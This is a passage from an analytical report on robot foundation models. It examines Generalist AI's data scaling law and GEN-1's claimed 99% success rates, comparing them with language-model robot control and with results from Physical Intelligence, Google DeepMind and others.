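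The claim is much weaker as a statement about what robots can do. A power screwdriver turns faster than any fingers, and a plain two-fingered gripper only opens and closes, however good the model is. Generalist itself writes that a specialised tool is sometimes "exactly right", and that some end effectors may teach the model little. The company also felt forced to build its own grippers to match its recording device, when a bought gripper would have been enough if hardware were secondary. A buyer should still expect to choose the tool for the job, but may be able to change it later without commissioning a new control program.

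### Language models as robot controllers

In the autumn of 2026 general-purpose language models began to control robots surprisingly well, even though the people who tried them had not trained them for robotics. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and the following week an OpenAI employee had the model paint the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm (Williams, 2026, *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*).

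The benchmarking firm behind Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) ran a more systematic test in simulation. It gave language models control of a virtual Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice episodes and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then faced ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. The leading models were OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol:

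| Model | Successes in 100 episodes | Score with partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 61 | 71.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 43 | 57.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 41 | 53.7 |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart that arrived by conveyor. Every model did badly at loading a dishwasher, and together they loaded five dishes in 90 episodes. No model finished an episode with any laundry in the washing machine. The models did best at tasks where the hard part was working out what to do, and worst at some of the handling jobs that Generalist collects data for.

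Tests on physical robots show a similar split. Huxiu's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra put a red block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20. Toropov, writing for the data company Toloka, had the model control a two-armed robot from camera images. The model succeeded 90% of the time on a test of choosing the right object, compared with 30% for a conventional control program. Each episode cost about $5.

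Speed is the other limitation. According to Huxiu, when somebody had GPT-6 Astra steer a four-legged robot directly at 50 commands a second, or one every 20 milliseconds, the attempt lasted five seconds because the model could not compute fast enough. For arm tasks, the model can choose a position for the gripper while ordinary software moves the joints, which works as long as nothing in the scene needs a quick response.

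Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines results from many robot benchmarks into one index. Language models rank first and second, ahead of every dedicated robot model. On the hardest tasks of one benchmark with physical robots, however, the best language model succeeded in only one attempt in ten. Counting failed attempts, each completed task took about 30 minutes and cost about $115, which is more than a factory would pay to have a box packed. That works out to about 3 minutes and $11.50 per attempt.

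The rate of improvement is more worrying for Generalist. Playground, which offers evaluations to model developers, measures progress by a model's odds of outscoring π0 on the same benchmark. The best model's odds had doubled about every five months for two years, but since September they have doubled about every five weeks. On precision tasks, which had shown no measurable progress for a year, the best model's odds rose 21-fold in three months. If the recent pace held for another year, the best model would finish nine in ten of those hardest tasks at about $12 each, compared with about a quarter of them at the slower two-year pace. Three months is a short period to extrapolate from, and two models released eight days apart account for most of the jump.

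Playground suspects that AI laboratories have started training their language models specifically for robots, because the newest leaders do much better than their coding ability would predict. If so, these results are not purely evidence that general knowledge helps more than physical data. They still weaken Florence's description of language training as a crutch, since models that began with language now lead the index. Generalist's models can't be compared directly because its posts on GEN-0, GEN-1 and GEN-1.5 include no scores on a shared public benchmark.

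A robot could also use both kinds of model. Toropov suggests further experiments that combine control code written by a language model with a network that moves the robot directly. The language model might read the work order and pick the next part, and a faster model trained on physical data would push the connector into place. Generalist would still have a product to sell, but a customer's instructions might go to another company's model first.

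## Whether more data predictably makes a better robot model

Researchers who train language models can predict, within limits, how much more data will improve a model. They train several smaller models, plot the errors and fit a curve to estimate how a bigger run should perform. This lets a company estimate the return before it spends the money. Generalist AI reported a curve of this kind for robots when it released GEN-0 in November 2025, and it relies largely on that curve to justify recording ever more manual work.

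### The formula

The curve is a scaling law, a formula that predicts how a model's error falls as data, model size or computation grows. Generalist's version covers data:

L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

D is the number of trajectories in the pretraining dataset. L(D) is the model's next-action prediction error on a particular set of tasks, after pretraining on D trajectories and post-training on a fixed amount of data for those tasks. D_c and α are constants the company finds by fitting the curve to its measurements. D_c is the dataset size at which the formula gives an error of 1, which sets the height of the curve, and the exponent α sets how steeply the error falls.

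Almost everything depends on α. Ten times the data multiplies the error by 10^−α, and halving the error takes 2^(1/α) times the data:

| α | Fall in error with 10 times the data | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 21% | about 1,000 times as much |
| 0.3 | 50% | about 10 times as much |

The text of the GEN-0 post gives no value for α, so 0.3 and 0.1 are only illustrations. Starting from GEN-0's 270,000 hours and adding 10,000 a week, the company would halve the error in a little under five years if α were 0.3 and in more than 500 years if it were 0.1. The growth to half a million hours by April 2026 would have cut the error by about 17% in the first case and 6% in the second.

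The formula also has no minimum error, so the predicted error approaches zero as data grows. That can't be right, because people do the same job in slightly different ways and no model can foresee every movement. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from Shanghai AI Laboratory, gives the more common form of the law, which adds a constant for the error that data cannot remove. The two forms can look almost identical over the range a company has measured and diverge beyond it. For example, if two-thirds of today's error were unpredictable variation, no amount of data would halve the total.

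### What the company tested

Generalist AI pretrained models on different amounts of its data and then fine-tuned each model on 16 sets of tasks at once, including building with Lego and packing fast food. More pretraining data lowered the error on all 16.

The company's worked example is Clothes Handling, which covers sorting, untangling, buttoning and hanging clothes in a real workplace. The company says the fitted curve can predict the error after pretraining on a billion trajectories. The 270,000-hour dataset contains 972 million seconds, so a billion separate trajectories from it would average less than a second each. Unless the company counts very short snippets as trajectories, it was predicting the error for a larger dataset than it had.

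Generalist also ran blind A/B tests on physical robots, in which evaluators didn't know which model was which. Among models post-trained on only 5.6 hours of task data, about 1% of what the company had, those with more pretraining finished the tasks more often. Models with the full pretraining and all of the task data, more than 550 hours, did best, with success rates of up to 99% in some cases. Different people had collected the pretraining and post-training data in different places, so overlap between the two datasets does not explain the gains.

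These blind trials are the best evidence in the post because they measure how often the robots finished the job. They show that more pretraining helped, though the company doesn't say how many trials it ran. It also fitted its formula to prediction errors rather than success rates, so the trials don't show that anyone could have calculated the improvement in advance.

In a separate experiment, Generalist compared models with 1, 6 and 7 billion parameters (weights) on a task it had kept out of training. The smallest model soon stopped improving during training, while the two larger ones kept improving. The company likens this to "ossification", a term from language-model research for a network that further training barely improves.

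Generalist calls the difference a "phase transition", but these three sizes are weak evidence for one. The company describes no model between 1 and 6 billion parameters, so the change could be sudden or gradual, and the small network may have run out of capacity. Generalist also notes that earlier reports of ossification involved language models with roughly 10 million parameters, and it takes the gap as a sign that physical skill needs more computation than abstract reasoning. That is possible, but the gap may also arise because its networks process video, which contains far more data than text.

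Either way, a company that keeps adding data also has to enlarge the model, which slows the robot's reactions.

### Eight datasets compared

Generalist buys recordings from several partner companies, so it needs to know whose are most useful. It pretrained models on eight datasets from three partners, which it labels A, B and C, and fine-tuned them on ten sets of long tasks. Some datasets contain recordings of specific tasks, some contain "do-anything" recordings, and others fall in between.

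The company scored the models in two ways. Mean squared error is the next-action prediction error, averaged over many moments. The other score, reverse KL divergence, compares the movements a model tends to produce with those people made:

reverse KL = average of [log q(â) − log p(â)]

Here â is a movement drawn from the model, q(â) is how likely the model is to produce it, and p(â) is how likely it is according to the recordings. The score rises when a model often produces movements that people seldom made, but it rises little when the model leaves out one of several methods people used. In the earlier example of reaching around a bottle, squared error favours the path through the middle, whereas reverse KL penalises that path and favours a model that picks one side. Each recording shows only one movement at each moment, so Generalist can only estimate this score, by assuming a bell curve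 around that movement.

These are the results for the tasks that test dexterity, in thousandths, with lower numbers better:

| Pretraining dataset | Mean squared error | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Partner A, set tasks | 3.077 | 2.006 |
| Partner A, middle category | 3.062 | 1.887 |
| Partner A, do-anything | 3.057 | 1.983 |
| Partner A, middle and do-anything together | 3.160 | 1.841 |
| Partner B, set tasks | 3.027 | 1.893 |
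| Partner B, middle category (objects) | 3.144 | 1.847 |
| Partner B, middle category (skills) | 3.020 | 1.826 |
| Partner C, do-anything | 3.062 | 1.921 |

The worst squared error is only about 5% above the best. The gap is about 4% on the other two groups of tasks, which test industrial applications and generalisation. Generalist doesn't report how much the scores change when it trains the same model twice on the same data, so some of the ranking could be due to chance.

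Small differences between partners could still be worth money, so a company that records 10,000 hours a week would want to know which one to pay. Under the scaling law, a 5% gap in error is equivalent to about 57% more data if α is 0.1, or 16% more if α is 0.3.

Partner A's combined dataset gives the oddest result. Its squared error is the worst of the eight on dexterity and applications and the second worst on generalisation, and either of its parts alone has a lower error in all three groups. Yet its reverse KL is the best of the eight on applications and generalisation. Generalist says models with this combination of scores tend to keep several ways of doing a task, which can help in later training by trial and error. The best dataset therefore depends on whether the company plans to do that training.

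Generalist concludes from its experiments that "data quality and diversity matters more than sheer volume". The table can't support the claim about volume, because it doesn't give the size of any dataset.

### From lower error to finished jobs

The formula matters to a buyer only if a lower error means more finished jobs, such as packed boxes. The evidence on this conflicts. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) cites an earlier study, robomimic, in which the version of a model with the lowest error on unseen recordings could perform 50 to 100% worse than the best version. It also cites a community experiment in which one model's error rose while its success rate in simulation improved.

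Zheng and colleagues found the opposite in tests at Nvidia, where the robot's scores rose almost in step as the prediction error fell.

Both findings can be true. The robomimic researchers compared versions of a model saved during training, whereas Zheng and colleagues compared models with very different amounts of pretraining. Prediction error may be a fair guide to big differences in pretraining but a poor way to choose between similar models. In that case, the blind trials and the scaling law support each other reasonably well, but the 5% gaps between Generalist's eight datasets may make no difference to how well a robot performs.

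### What other groups have measured

Nobody outside Generalist can check its curve, because the company has not released the data or the models. Other groups have published scaling studies, and some measured success directly.

*Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025) tested a robot model called GO-1 with up to a million demonstrations. *LAPT-Scale* (2026) kept the robot data fixed and added human video, using labels from a second model in place of the missing movement data. *Open-HumanWAM* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) covered the largest range, pretraining on between 100 and 50,000 hours of human video and then testing on 50 two-armed tasks in simulation.

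A rough way to compare these with Generalist's formula is to treat the distance from a perfect score as the error, and find the α that would connect each study's first and last results:

| Test | Pretraining data | Score | Equivalent α |
|---|---|---|---|
| GO-1 | 100,000 to 1 million demonstrations | 0.47 to 0.58 | 0.10 |
| Nvidia's five-fingered robot | 1,000 to 20,000 hours | 0.30 to 0.71 | 0.29 |
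| Robot with labelled human video | 1,000 to 5,000 hours | 63.3% to 85.0% | 0.56 |
| Simulated tasks, new backgrounds | 100 to 50,000 hours | 49.1% to 73.2% | 0.10 |
| Simulated tasks, familiar scenes | 100 to 50,000 hours | 87.4% to 89.0% | close to 0 |

The tests used different tasks and scoring methods, so the last column is only a rough guide. More data improved results in every test except the familiar scenes, but the rate of improvement varied greatly. The 0.56 figure comes from only a fivefold increase in data and probably would not hold with more data. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) reports the same upward trend on three makes of robot as data increased from 3,000 to 20,000 hours.

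The success rate in familiar scenes barely changed because that model already succeeded 87.9% of the time without any human video. The extra video improved its performance in surroundings that differed from its robot demonstrations. For a factory with fixed lighting and one product, a larger pretraining dataset might add little to the success rate, though it could still make the robot cheaper to set up. In an earlier version of the simulated tests, a model with 5,000 hours of pretraining and 25 demonstrations per task did better on new backgrounds than one with 500 hours and 50 demonstrations (42.0% against 37.9%). Generalist says its formula can calculate this trade-off between pretraining and task data.

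Variety mattered as well as volume. Ma and colleagues built one series of datasets in which the number of tasks grew with the hours, from 62 tasks at 100 hours to 2,288 at 5,000. A second series covered all 2,288 tasks from the start. Success rose more steeply in the first series, but mostly because its narrow datasets started lower, since both series ended with the same 5,000-hour dataset. At equal hours, broader coverage was better. *Physical AI* calls this the most consistent finding in the field, and cites a study in which extra demonstrations in places the data already covered stopped helping beyond a threshold. This supports Generalist's practice of sending grippers to thousands of homes and workplaces, and it means that hours alone are a poor measure of the company's data.

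*HumanScale* (Ma, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a second paper led by the same researcher, supports the company's choice of human recordings. It compares a model pretrained on human video with one pretrained on robot recordings, using up to 5,000 hours of each. On tasks outside the post-training data, the error kept falling as human video was added but stalled with robot recordings. But fifty times as much human video cut the error on these tasks by only 13%, an α of about 0.035.

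In *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics*, Sartor and Thompson (2024) reviewed 327 papers and fitted a separate curve to each set of results on how performance changes with the amount of data. The median exponent was 0.217, so halving the failure rate takes about 24 times as much data. On unfamiliar tasks, the average exponent was 0.155, so halving it takes about 87 times as much. Most of the studies had only a few data points and covered no more than a tenfold range.

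Judging by these numbers, pretraining data alone is also unlikely to make a robot dependable enough for a factory. Going from 90% to 99% success means cutting failures tenfold, which would take about 40,000 times the data at Sartor and Thompson's median exponent. GEN-0 reached its highest success rates only with hundreds of hours of task data in addition to pretraining. GEN-1 later reached 99% on some tasks with about an hour of robot data each, but its engineers had both added pretraining data and changed the training methods.

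Sartor and Thompson had already collected scores of scaling laws in robotics before GEN-0, and the GO-1 researchers fitted a power law to pretraining data in July 2025. These findings undercut the claim in Generalist's GEN-1 post that GEN-0 showed "for the first time that scaling laws exist in robotics". GEN-0 was new in the amount of data it used.

### Beyond the measured range

A curve can fit its data almost perfectly and still fail further out. Zheng and colleagues fitted this one to five dataset sizes:

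L = 0.024 − 0.003 × ln(D)

D has to be in thousands of hours for the numbers to make sense, although the paper gives the unit as hours. The fit is nearly exact (R² = 0.9983, where 1 is perfect), but it predicts zero error at about 3 million hours and negative error beyond that. Zheng and colleagues sensibly decline to extrapolate.

*RoboJEPA* (2026) directly tests extrapolation in world models for robots. The researchers fitted several curves to the errors of models with up to 2 billion parameters, then used the curves to predict the errors of models with 4 and 8 billion. The standard power law, which has a constant exponent like Generalist's, missed by two to three times as much as the best alternative. This shows that a formula that fits small training runs can predict larger ones poorly, but not that Generalist's formula is wrong, because the curves tracked computation rather than hours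 of recordings.

Dyna Robotics (2026), a competitor of Generalist, announced the largest test so far in August. It said it had pretrained a model on over a million hours of human video, about twice the total Generalist has reported, and that performance rose "smoothly and predictably" with no plateau. After further training on 14 tasks, its robots' average score was 20% with 1,000 hours of pretraining, 28% with 10,000, 45% with 100,000 and 53% with a million. These results are encouraging for companies that rely on human data, though Dyna sells robots and has a commercial interest in reporting them.

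Performance on single tasks improves less predictably than the average. Dyna's robots never turned a key in a lockbox with up to 100,000 hours of pretraining, but with a million hours they did it 90% of the time. A customer who needed that one job done could not have predicted the jump from the first three results. Generalist says it uses its estimates to guide conversations with partners about particular tasks, where such jumps would cause the most trouble.

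### The data gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks that data will eventually produce general-purpose robots but that this could take a very long time. In *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (2025), he estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view everything used to train a large vision-language model. The largest teleoperated robot dataset he knew of was about one year long.

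Goldberg wrote this three months before GEN-0. Generalist's half a million hours of recordings amount to 57 years, counting day and night, which is far more than one year but less than a thousandth of his target. At 10,000 hours a week, the company would need almost 1,700 years to reach it. *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap* (Goldberg and Euchner, 2026), an interview published in January, again discusses a massive shortage of training data for robots.

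His comparison sets a very high standard, though, because language models became useful long before they had trained on 100,000 years of material. GPT-3's 300 billion tokens are roughly 225 billion words, which would take about 1,700 years to read nonstop at 250 words a minute. By that measure, Generalist has about a thirtieth as much data as GPT-3 had. An hour of reading is also not equivalent to an hour of handling objects, and nobody knows how to convert one to the other.

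Goldberg proposes putting robots to work now by combining learned models with conventional engineering, and letting them collect data on the job. He co-founded Ambi Robotics, which does this with parcel-sorting machines and gathered 22 years of robot data in four years. He has a commercial interest in the argument, but his company's figure is evidence that working robots can produce large amounts of data. That data has limited variety, however, because it comes mostly from handling parcels.

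Generalist AI takes the opposite view in its GEN-0 post, under the heading "Robotics is No Longer Limited By Data", citing the size and growth of its dataset and its worldwide collection network. In the GEN-1 post, the company argues that recordings from wearable devices can replace large teleoperation datasets, and it compares its progress to that of language models. GPT-2 showed that the method could be scaled up but was hard to use in products, and GPT-3, a larger version, was good enough to sell for some jobs. Generalist likewise expects each new generation of its models to master harder tasks, but concedes that GEN-1 does not reach 99% on everything the company has tried. By August 2026, GEN-1.5 had been pretraining for over eight months, and the company said of its improvement, "We do not yet see where that curve asymptotes."

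The company makes a convincing case for its method of collecting data. The GEN-0 heading's claim that the company is no longer limited by data goes too far, because the company is raising money for a larger data operation. The later models are also weak evidence for the scaling law. GEN-1 had more data than GEN-0, but it also had new training methods and new ways of running the model, and the engineers changed GEN-1.5's design during pretraining. Any of these changes could have lowered the error.

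*Physical AI* recommends a cleaner test, in which researchers use small runs to predict the result of a larger one and then check the prediction. Generalist was well placed to run this test because it had a fitted curve in November 2025 and nearly twice the data five months later. But it doesn't say in its GEN-1 post whether the error matched the curve's prediction.

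## How the model reaches 99 percent success on chosen tasks

Generalist published success rates for GEN-1 instead of prediction errors. In April 2026 it reported that the model completed three tasks 99% of the time: servicing robot vacuum cleaners, folding boxes and packing phones into cases. GEN-0 had averaged 64% on the same tasks. The company describes GEN-1 as more of a "system" than a model because much of its performance depends on software around the weights.

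### Adapting GEN-1 to a task

Generalist first fine-tunes the model on about one hour of robot recordings, not counting any recordings of people doing the same job. At GEN-0's pace of about 34 seconds a box, an hour is only enough time to fold about 100 boxes. In some tests, GEN-1 matched GEN-0 with a tenth of the task data and a tenth of the fine-tuning steps.

Fine-tuning teaches a model to copy its examples, including the hesitations, so it does not train the robot to work faster than the people who taught it. Reinforcement learning can, because the robot attempts the task itself and training makes the movements that led to success more likely.

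The difficulty is deciding which movements deserve the credit. A 12-second box fold contains hundreds of small movements, and a single result at the end (folded or not folded) doesn't show which ones helped. Physical Intelligence uses a value function, a network that estimates at any moment how close the robot is to finishing. MindStudio, a software company that explains the method on its blog, compares it to a general sense of "time to success". A simple way to score a movement with such an estimate would be:

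score = time left before the movement − time the movement takes − time left after it

Suppose the value function estimates that 10 seconds of work remain. If a one-second movement leaves 8 seconds, it scores 10 − 1 − 8 = +1. If the robot instead spends that second knocking a flap open again and 14 seconds remain, the score is −5. Training favours movements with high scores, which rewards speed as well as success. Physical Intelligence trains one value function on many tasks, so each new task needs fewer practice attempts.

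Physical Intelligence applied reinforcement learning to a model called π\*0.6 in November 2025. The company said at the time that its latest model could double a robot's throughput, according to The Robot Report's *Physical Intelligence raises $600M to advance robot foundation models* (2025).

Generalist lists "learning from experience" among GEN-1's ingredients, but it has not published the algorithm or the number of practice attempts. It also doesn't say whether those attempts count towards the one hour of robot data. If they don't, total robot time could be much longer, since 1,000 practice folds at GEN-1's speed would take more than three hours.

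The next ingredient, "multimodal human guidance", is even vaguer. It presumably means that people correct the robot in more than one way, such as by speaking to it and steering it. A result from Physical Intelligence gives some idea of how much guidance can matter. In an early experiment with its π0.7 model, a robot succeeded only 5% of the time at a task with an air fryer. Researchers then spent about half an hour improving how they explained the task, and success rose to 95% without any retraining, according to BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain*.

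Finally, Generalist changed how GEN-1 runs on the robot. It developed new forms of paged attention, which stores a network's intermediate results in small blocks of memory, so the model could keep up with the arm. It also made the low-level controls smoother and more precise. As with Harmonic Reasoning, the company has published no test that shows how much each ingredient contributes.

### The three tasks behind the average

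Generalist compared GEN-1 with the November 2025 version of GEN-0 and with a version of GEN-0 that had no pretraining:

| Task | GEN-1 | GEN-0 | No pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 99% | 50% | 2% |
| Folding boxes | 99% | 81% | 13% |
| Packing phones | 99% | 62% | 42% |

The company's headline averages are 99%, 64% and 19%. They match the averages of these three rows:

GEN-0: (50 + 81 + 62) ÷ 3 = 64.3

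No pretraining: (2 + 13 + 42) ÷ 3 = 19

The claim about "tasks where previous models achieve 64%" appears to rest on three tasks, and the "previous models" are Generalist's own. The company also showed GEN-1 sorting car parts into kits, folding T-shirts and packing blocks, but gave no comparison rates for those tasks.

The last two columns are the best evidence for pretraining, although it mattered less for phones, where the model without it already managed 42%.

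GEN-1 fails about 50 times less often than GEN-0 on vacuums, 38 times less often on phones and 19 times less often on boxes. Its dataset is less than twice the size of GEN-0's. That much extra data would cut failures by only about an eighth at the median exponent Sartor and Thompson found across robotics studies. Most of the improvement therefore probably came from the company's other changes to GEN-1 rather than the extra recordings.

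GEN-0 had also improved since November. Generalist notes that it had shown a better version at Nvidia's GTC conference, on a task similar to phone packing. The table may therefore overstate the gain over the company's best earlier model.

### How fast it works

GEN-1 folded a box in 12.1 seconds, 2.8 times as fast as GEN-0 and Physical Intelligence's π0, which each took about 34 seconds with identical boxes. π\*0.6 also took about 34 seconds, but with a slightly different box. GEN-1 packed a phone in 15.5 seconds, also 2.8 times as fast as GEN-0, which implies that GEN-0 took about 43 seconds.

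The clock for the box comparison runs from when the robot touches the box to fold it until the fold is complete. It leaves out fetching the flat cardboard, moving the finished box away and waiting for the next one. This is a reasonable way to compare models whose videos show different setups, but a factory's output depends on the whole cycle. At 12.1 seconds a box, the robot would fold about 300 an hour. If handling added 8 seconds to each, it would fold about 180.

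*This Week in Robotic Learning (TWIRL) #2* points out that box folding is the only GEN-1 task that another company's model had clearly attempted. It rates GEN-1's laundry folding as less impressive than that of Physical Intelligence, whose robot folded a mixture of clothes in a home it had not seen before.

Reliability is also harder to achieve when the arm moves faster, because objects slide differently, camera images blur and the network has less time to react. Generalist reports the folding time and the success rate separately, without saying whether the same runs produced both.

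### What a streak proves

The company's most striking evidence is a set of long videos in which GEN-1 repeats a task without a person stepping in. A streak with no failures puts a limit on how often the robot is likely to fail. If the robot fails with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

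(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3. A robot that failed more often than 3/n would produce such a streak less than 5% of the time, so statisticians say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n. Generalist's streaks support very different claims:

| Task | Successes in a row | Failure rate below | Success rate above |
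|---|---|---|---|
| Packing blocks | 1,800 | 0.17% | 99.8% |
| Servicing vacuums | 200 | 1.5% | 98.5% |
| Folding boxes | 200 | 1.5% | 98.5% |
| Packing phones | 100 | 3% | 97% |
| Folding T-shirts | 86 | 3.5% | 96.5% |

Establishing a 99% success rate takes 300 successes in a row, and 99.9% takes 3,000. Only the block streak is long enough to establish 99% by itself. For the car parts, the company reports more than an hour without intervention but doesn't give the number of successes.

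The calculation also assumes that someone decided in advance which attempts to count. A company that films for days and shows its best run has much weaker evidence. A robot that fails at one box in 50 has less than a 2% chance of folding the next 200 without a failure. But if it keeps going, it will need about 2,800 folds on average to produce a run of 200, which takes a little over nine hours at 12.1 seconds each. Generalist doesn't say how it chose its runs, so the box and vacuum streaks can't rule out a success rate of 98%.

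Selecting the best run can't explain how GEN-1 packed 1,800 blocks in a row. A robot with a 99% chance of packing each block would need to attempt about seven billion blocks, on average, to get a streak that long. GEN-1's success rate on this task is therefore almost certainly above 99%, though picking up blocks and putting them down is also one of the simplest jobs in the set.

The attempts aren't fully independent either. A worn gripper, a change in the light or a badly cut batch of cardboard can cause many failures together, and an hour of filming may include none of these. A streak of successes on one robot with one supply of boxes is good evidence of how the robot will perform in the next hour under the same conditions, but weaker evidence of how it will perform next month.

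The 99% rates in the comparison table have a similar weakness, because Generalist doesn't give the number of trials behind them. If the robot failed once in 100 attempts, for example, a 95% confidence interval for its true success rate would run from about 94.6% to almost 100%.

Generalist also selected which tasks to show. GEN-1 did not reach 99% on every task the company tried, and TWIRL asks whether it did so on nearly all of them, half or a fifth. The company has not said, though the answer matters a great deal to a customer with a new task in mind.

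### What one failure in a hundred costs

At 300 folds an hour, a 1% failure rate means three failures an hour, or 24 in an eight-hour shift. If each failure stops the robot for two minutes while a worker clears it, the robot loses six minutes an hour, and one worker could look after ten robots at most. At 99.9%, the robot would fail about once every three hours and twenty minutes, and the same worker could in principle cover 100. For a customer, going from 99% to 99.9% may be worth more than going from 90% to 99%, because it determines whether someone has to watch the robot.

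Some failures also cost more than others. A badly folded box wastes some cardboard, but a cracked phone screen costs far more. A robot that packs a phone every 15.5 seconds handles about 230 an hour, so a 1% failure rate affects more than two phones an hour. Generalist acknowledges in its post that some tasks would need higher success rates or speeds than GEN-1 offers.

Longer jobs fail more often because every step has to succeed. If a job has ten steps and each works 99% of the time, the whole job works about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰). With 20 steps, that falls to 82%. To finish a ten-step job 99% of the time, the robot needs a 99.9% success rate on each step. At its average success rate of 64%, GEN-0 would complete a chain of ten tasks about once in 87 tries.

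This arithmetic treats every slip as final, so it overstates how often a robot that can recover will fail. If the robot notices a failed step and a second attempt also works 99% of the time, the failure rate for that step falls from 1% to 0.01%. Generalist calls this ability improvisation and counts it as part of "mastery", along with reliability and speed. In the car-parts task, when a knock left GEN-1 with a bad grip on a washer, it could put the washer down and grasp it again, push it partway into its slot to turn it, or use its other hand. The company says these movements were well outside the training data. Improvised movements can also be a safety problem, and a recovery that takes 20 seconds still slows the line. The company doesn't report how often recovery worked.

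### What other developers report

The most reliable commercial robots do narrower work than GEN-1. Shortly before GEN-1 came out, Rivière and Denain (2026) reviewed robot capabilities for Epoch AI in *Where Autonomy Works*. Roboticists told them that deployed warehouse robots, which pick up goods or unload boxes, succeed over 99% of the time and possibly 99.9%. These robots work in spaces that companies can design around them. One of them, Amazon's Vulcan, handles items from books to bags of sweets at close to human speed and calls a person when it can't manage. GEN-1's 99% is therefore not a record for robots, but it is unusual because one base model reached it on several fiddly tasks with little robot data for each.

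Google DeepMind has the strongest recent factory result among the large laboratories. It announced its new vision-language-action model, Gemini Robotics 2.5, on 10 November (Parada, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, 2026). A humanoid robot on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany picked up loose metal brackets and put them into designated containers with 96% success, according to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026). Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands while a second model tracked the overall job. 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes that Google DeepMind did not disclose how long the trial lasted, how many attempts it included or how fast the line ran.

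It is also unclear whether the 96% refers to single brackets or full containers. If it refers to single brackets, the robot would fill a container of ten correctly only about 66% of the time, which would be unusable on a production line. If it refers to full containers of ten, the robot handled each bracket correctly about 99.6% of the time, which would be an excellent result.

Google DeepMind is more open than Generalist about tasks its models do badly. Gemini Robotics 2.5 closed a toolbox lid 93% of the time and took down a hanging cup 75% of the time, but swept rubbish into a dustpan only 52% of the time, according to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026). The earlier model scored 0%, 29% and 0% on the same tasks. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* lists similarly uneven results for the previous generation, which unscrewed a light bulb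 92% of the time but screwed one in only 36% of the time. If Generalist's results on unpublished tasks are as uneven, its six demonstrations make GEN-1 look more reliable than it is.

Physical Intelligence has published figures from work at customers' sites. In February 2026 its π0.6 model ran a laundry robot without help 92% of the time and packed 165 items an hour in a warehouse, according to RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026). The 92% is a share of time, so a person was helping for nearly five minutes in each hour. It isn't comparable with GEN-1's success rate, which is measured per task. In the same month, Physical Intelligence quoted a partner who said π0.6 left its remote staff, who step in when robots get stuck, less tired.

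The π0.7 model followed in April. Machine Herald (2026), an AI-written news site, reports that the general model matched or beat the company's earlier specialist models at folding laundry, making espresso and assembling boxes. The company had tuned each specialist with reinforcement learning. If the result holds up, a developer may not need a separate round of practice for every job.

Physical Intelligence's latest release, described in *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), lets customers adapt a model themselves. They upload recordings, fine-tune the model on the company's computers, test it and use the failures to decide what to record next. Almond, a start-up that makes robot arms, had an arm smoothing rough edges off parts after four days. The October announcement gives examples like this instead of success rates. It also mentions that some customers had trouble with network connections,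 an extra source of failure when the model runs in the cloud.

Humanoid robots in warehouses have reached success rates of roughly 90% to 95%. Rivière and Denain report that a Figure robot in an uncut, hour-long video sorted parcels with about 95% accuracy, at roughly a quarter of a worker's speed. Siemens reports that a humanoid called HMND 01 moved 60 containers an hour in the company's logistics operation, with success rates above 90%. Even at that slow pace, a 10% failure rate would mean six failures an hour.

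Success rates drop sharply when the surroundings are new. Figure tested its Helix 2.5 model in 30 unfamiliar homes, on jobs such as making beds and folding towels, and counted only fully completed tasks. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that the robots succeeded in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a model trained without the company's recordings of human behaviour. That supports Generalist's approach of learning from people, but it also shows how much a figure like 99% depends on a familiar workplace. Rivière and Denain advise readers not to assume that a robot can handle new objects or places unless a test shows it.

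### Tests by outsiders

Nearly all of these figures come from the companies that built the models, and press coverage of GEN-1 doesn't independently confirm its results. The Robot Report's *Generalist introduces GEN-1 general-purpose model for physical AI* (2026) and SiliconANGLE's *Generalist releases highly capable GEN-1 robotic intelligence AI foundation model* (2026) attribute the results to Generalist, and Ars Technica presents "production-level success rates" as the company's description.

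In December 2025, Physical Intelligence took on the Robot Olympics, a set of very hard household challenges. An outsider designed them, so the company could not choose tasks to suit its model, though it ran the trials itself. Rivière and Denain put the model's average success at about 52%, with under nine hours of data for most tasks. The difference from GEN-1's 99% probably has more to do with who picked the tasks than with which model is better.

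Rivière and Denain also describe an unusually large comparison by the Toyota Research Institute, with 1,800 trials on real robots and 47,000 in simulation. The institute fine-tuned a pretrained model and tested it against models each trained for one task. The pretrained model did as well or better on nearly all tasks. The institute was testing its own model, but the number of trials makes luck a much less likely explanation. The result also agrees with the gap between GEN-0 and the version without pretraining.

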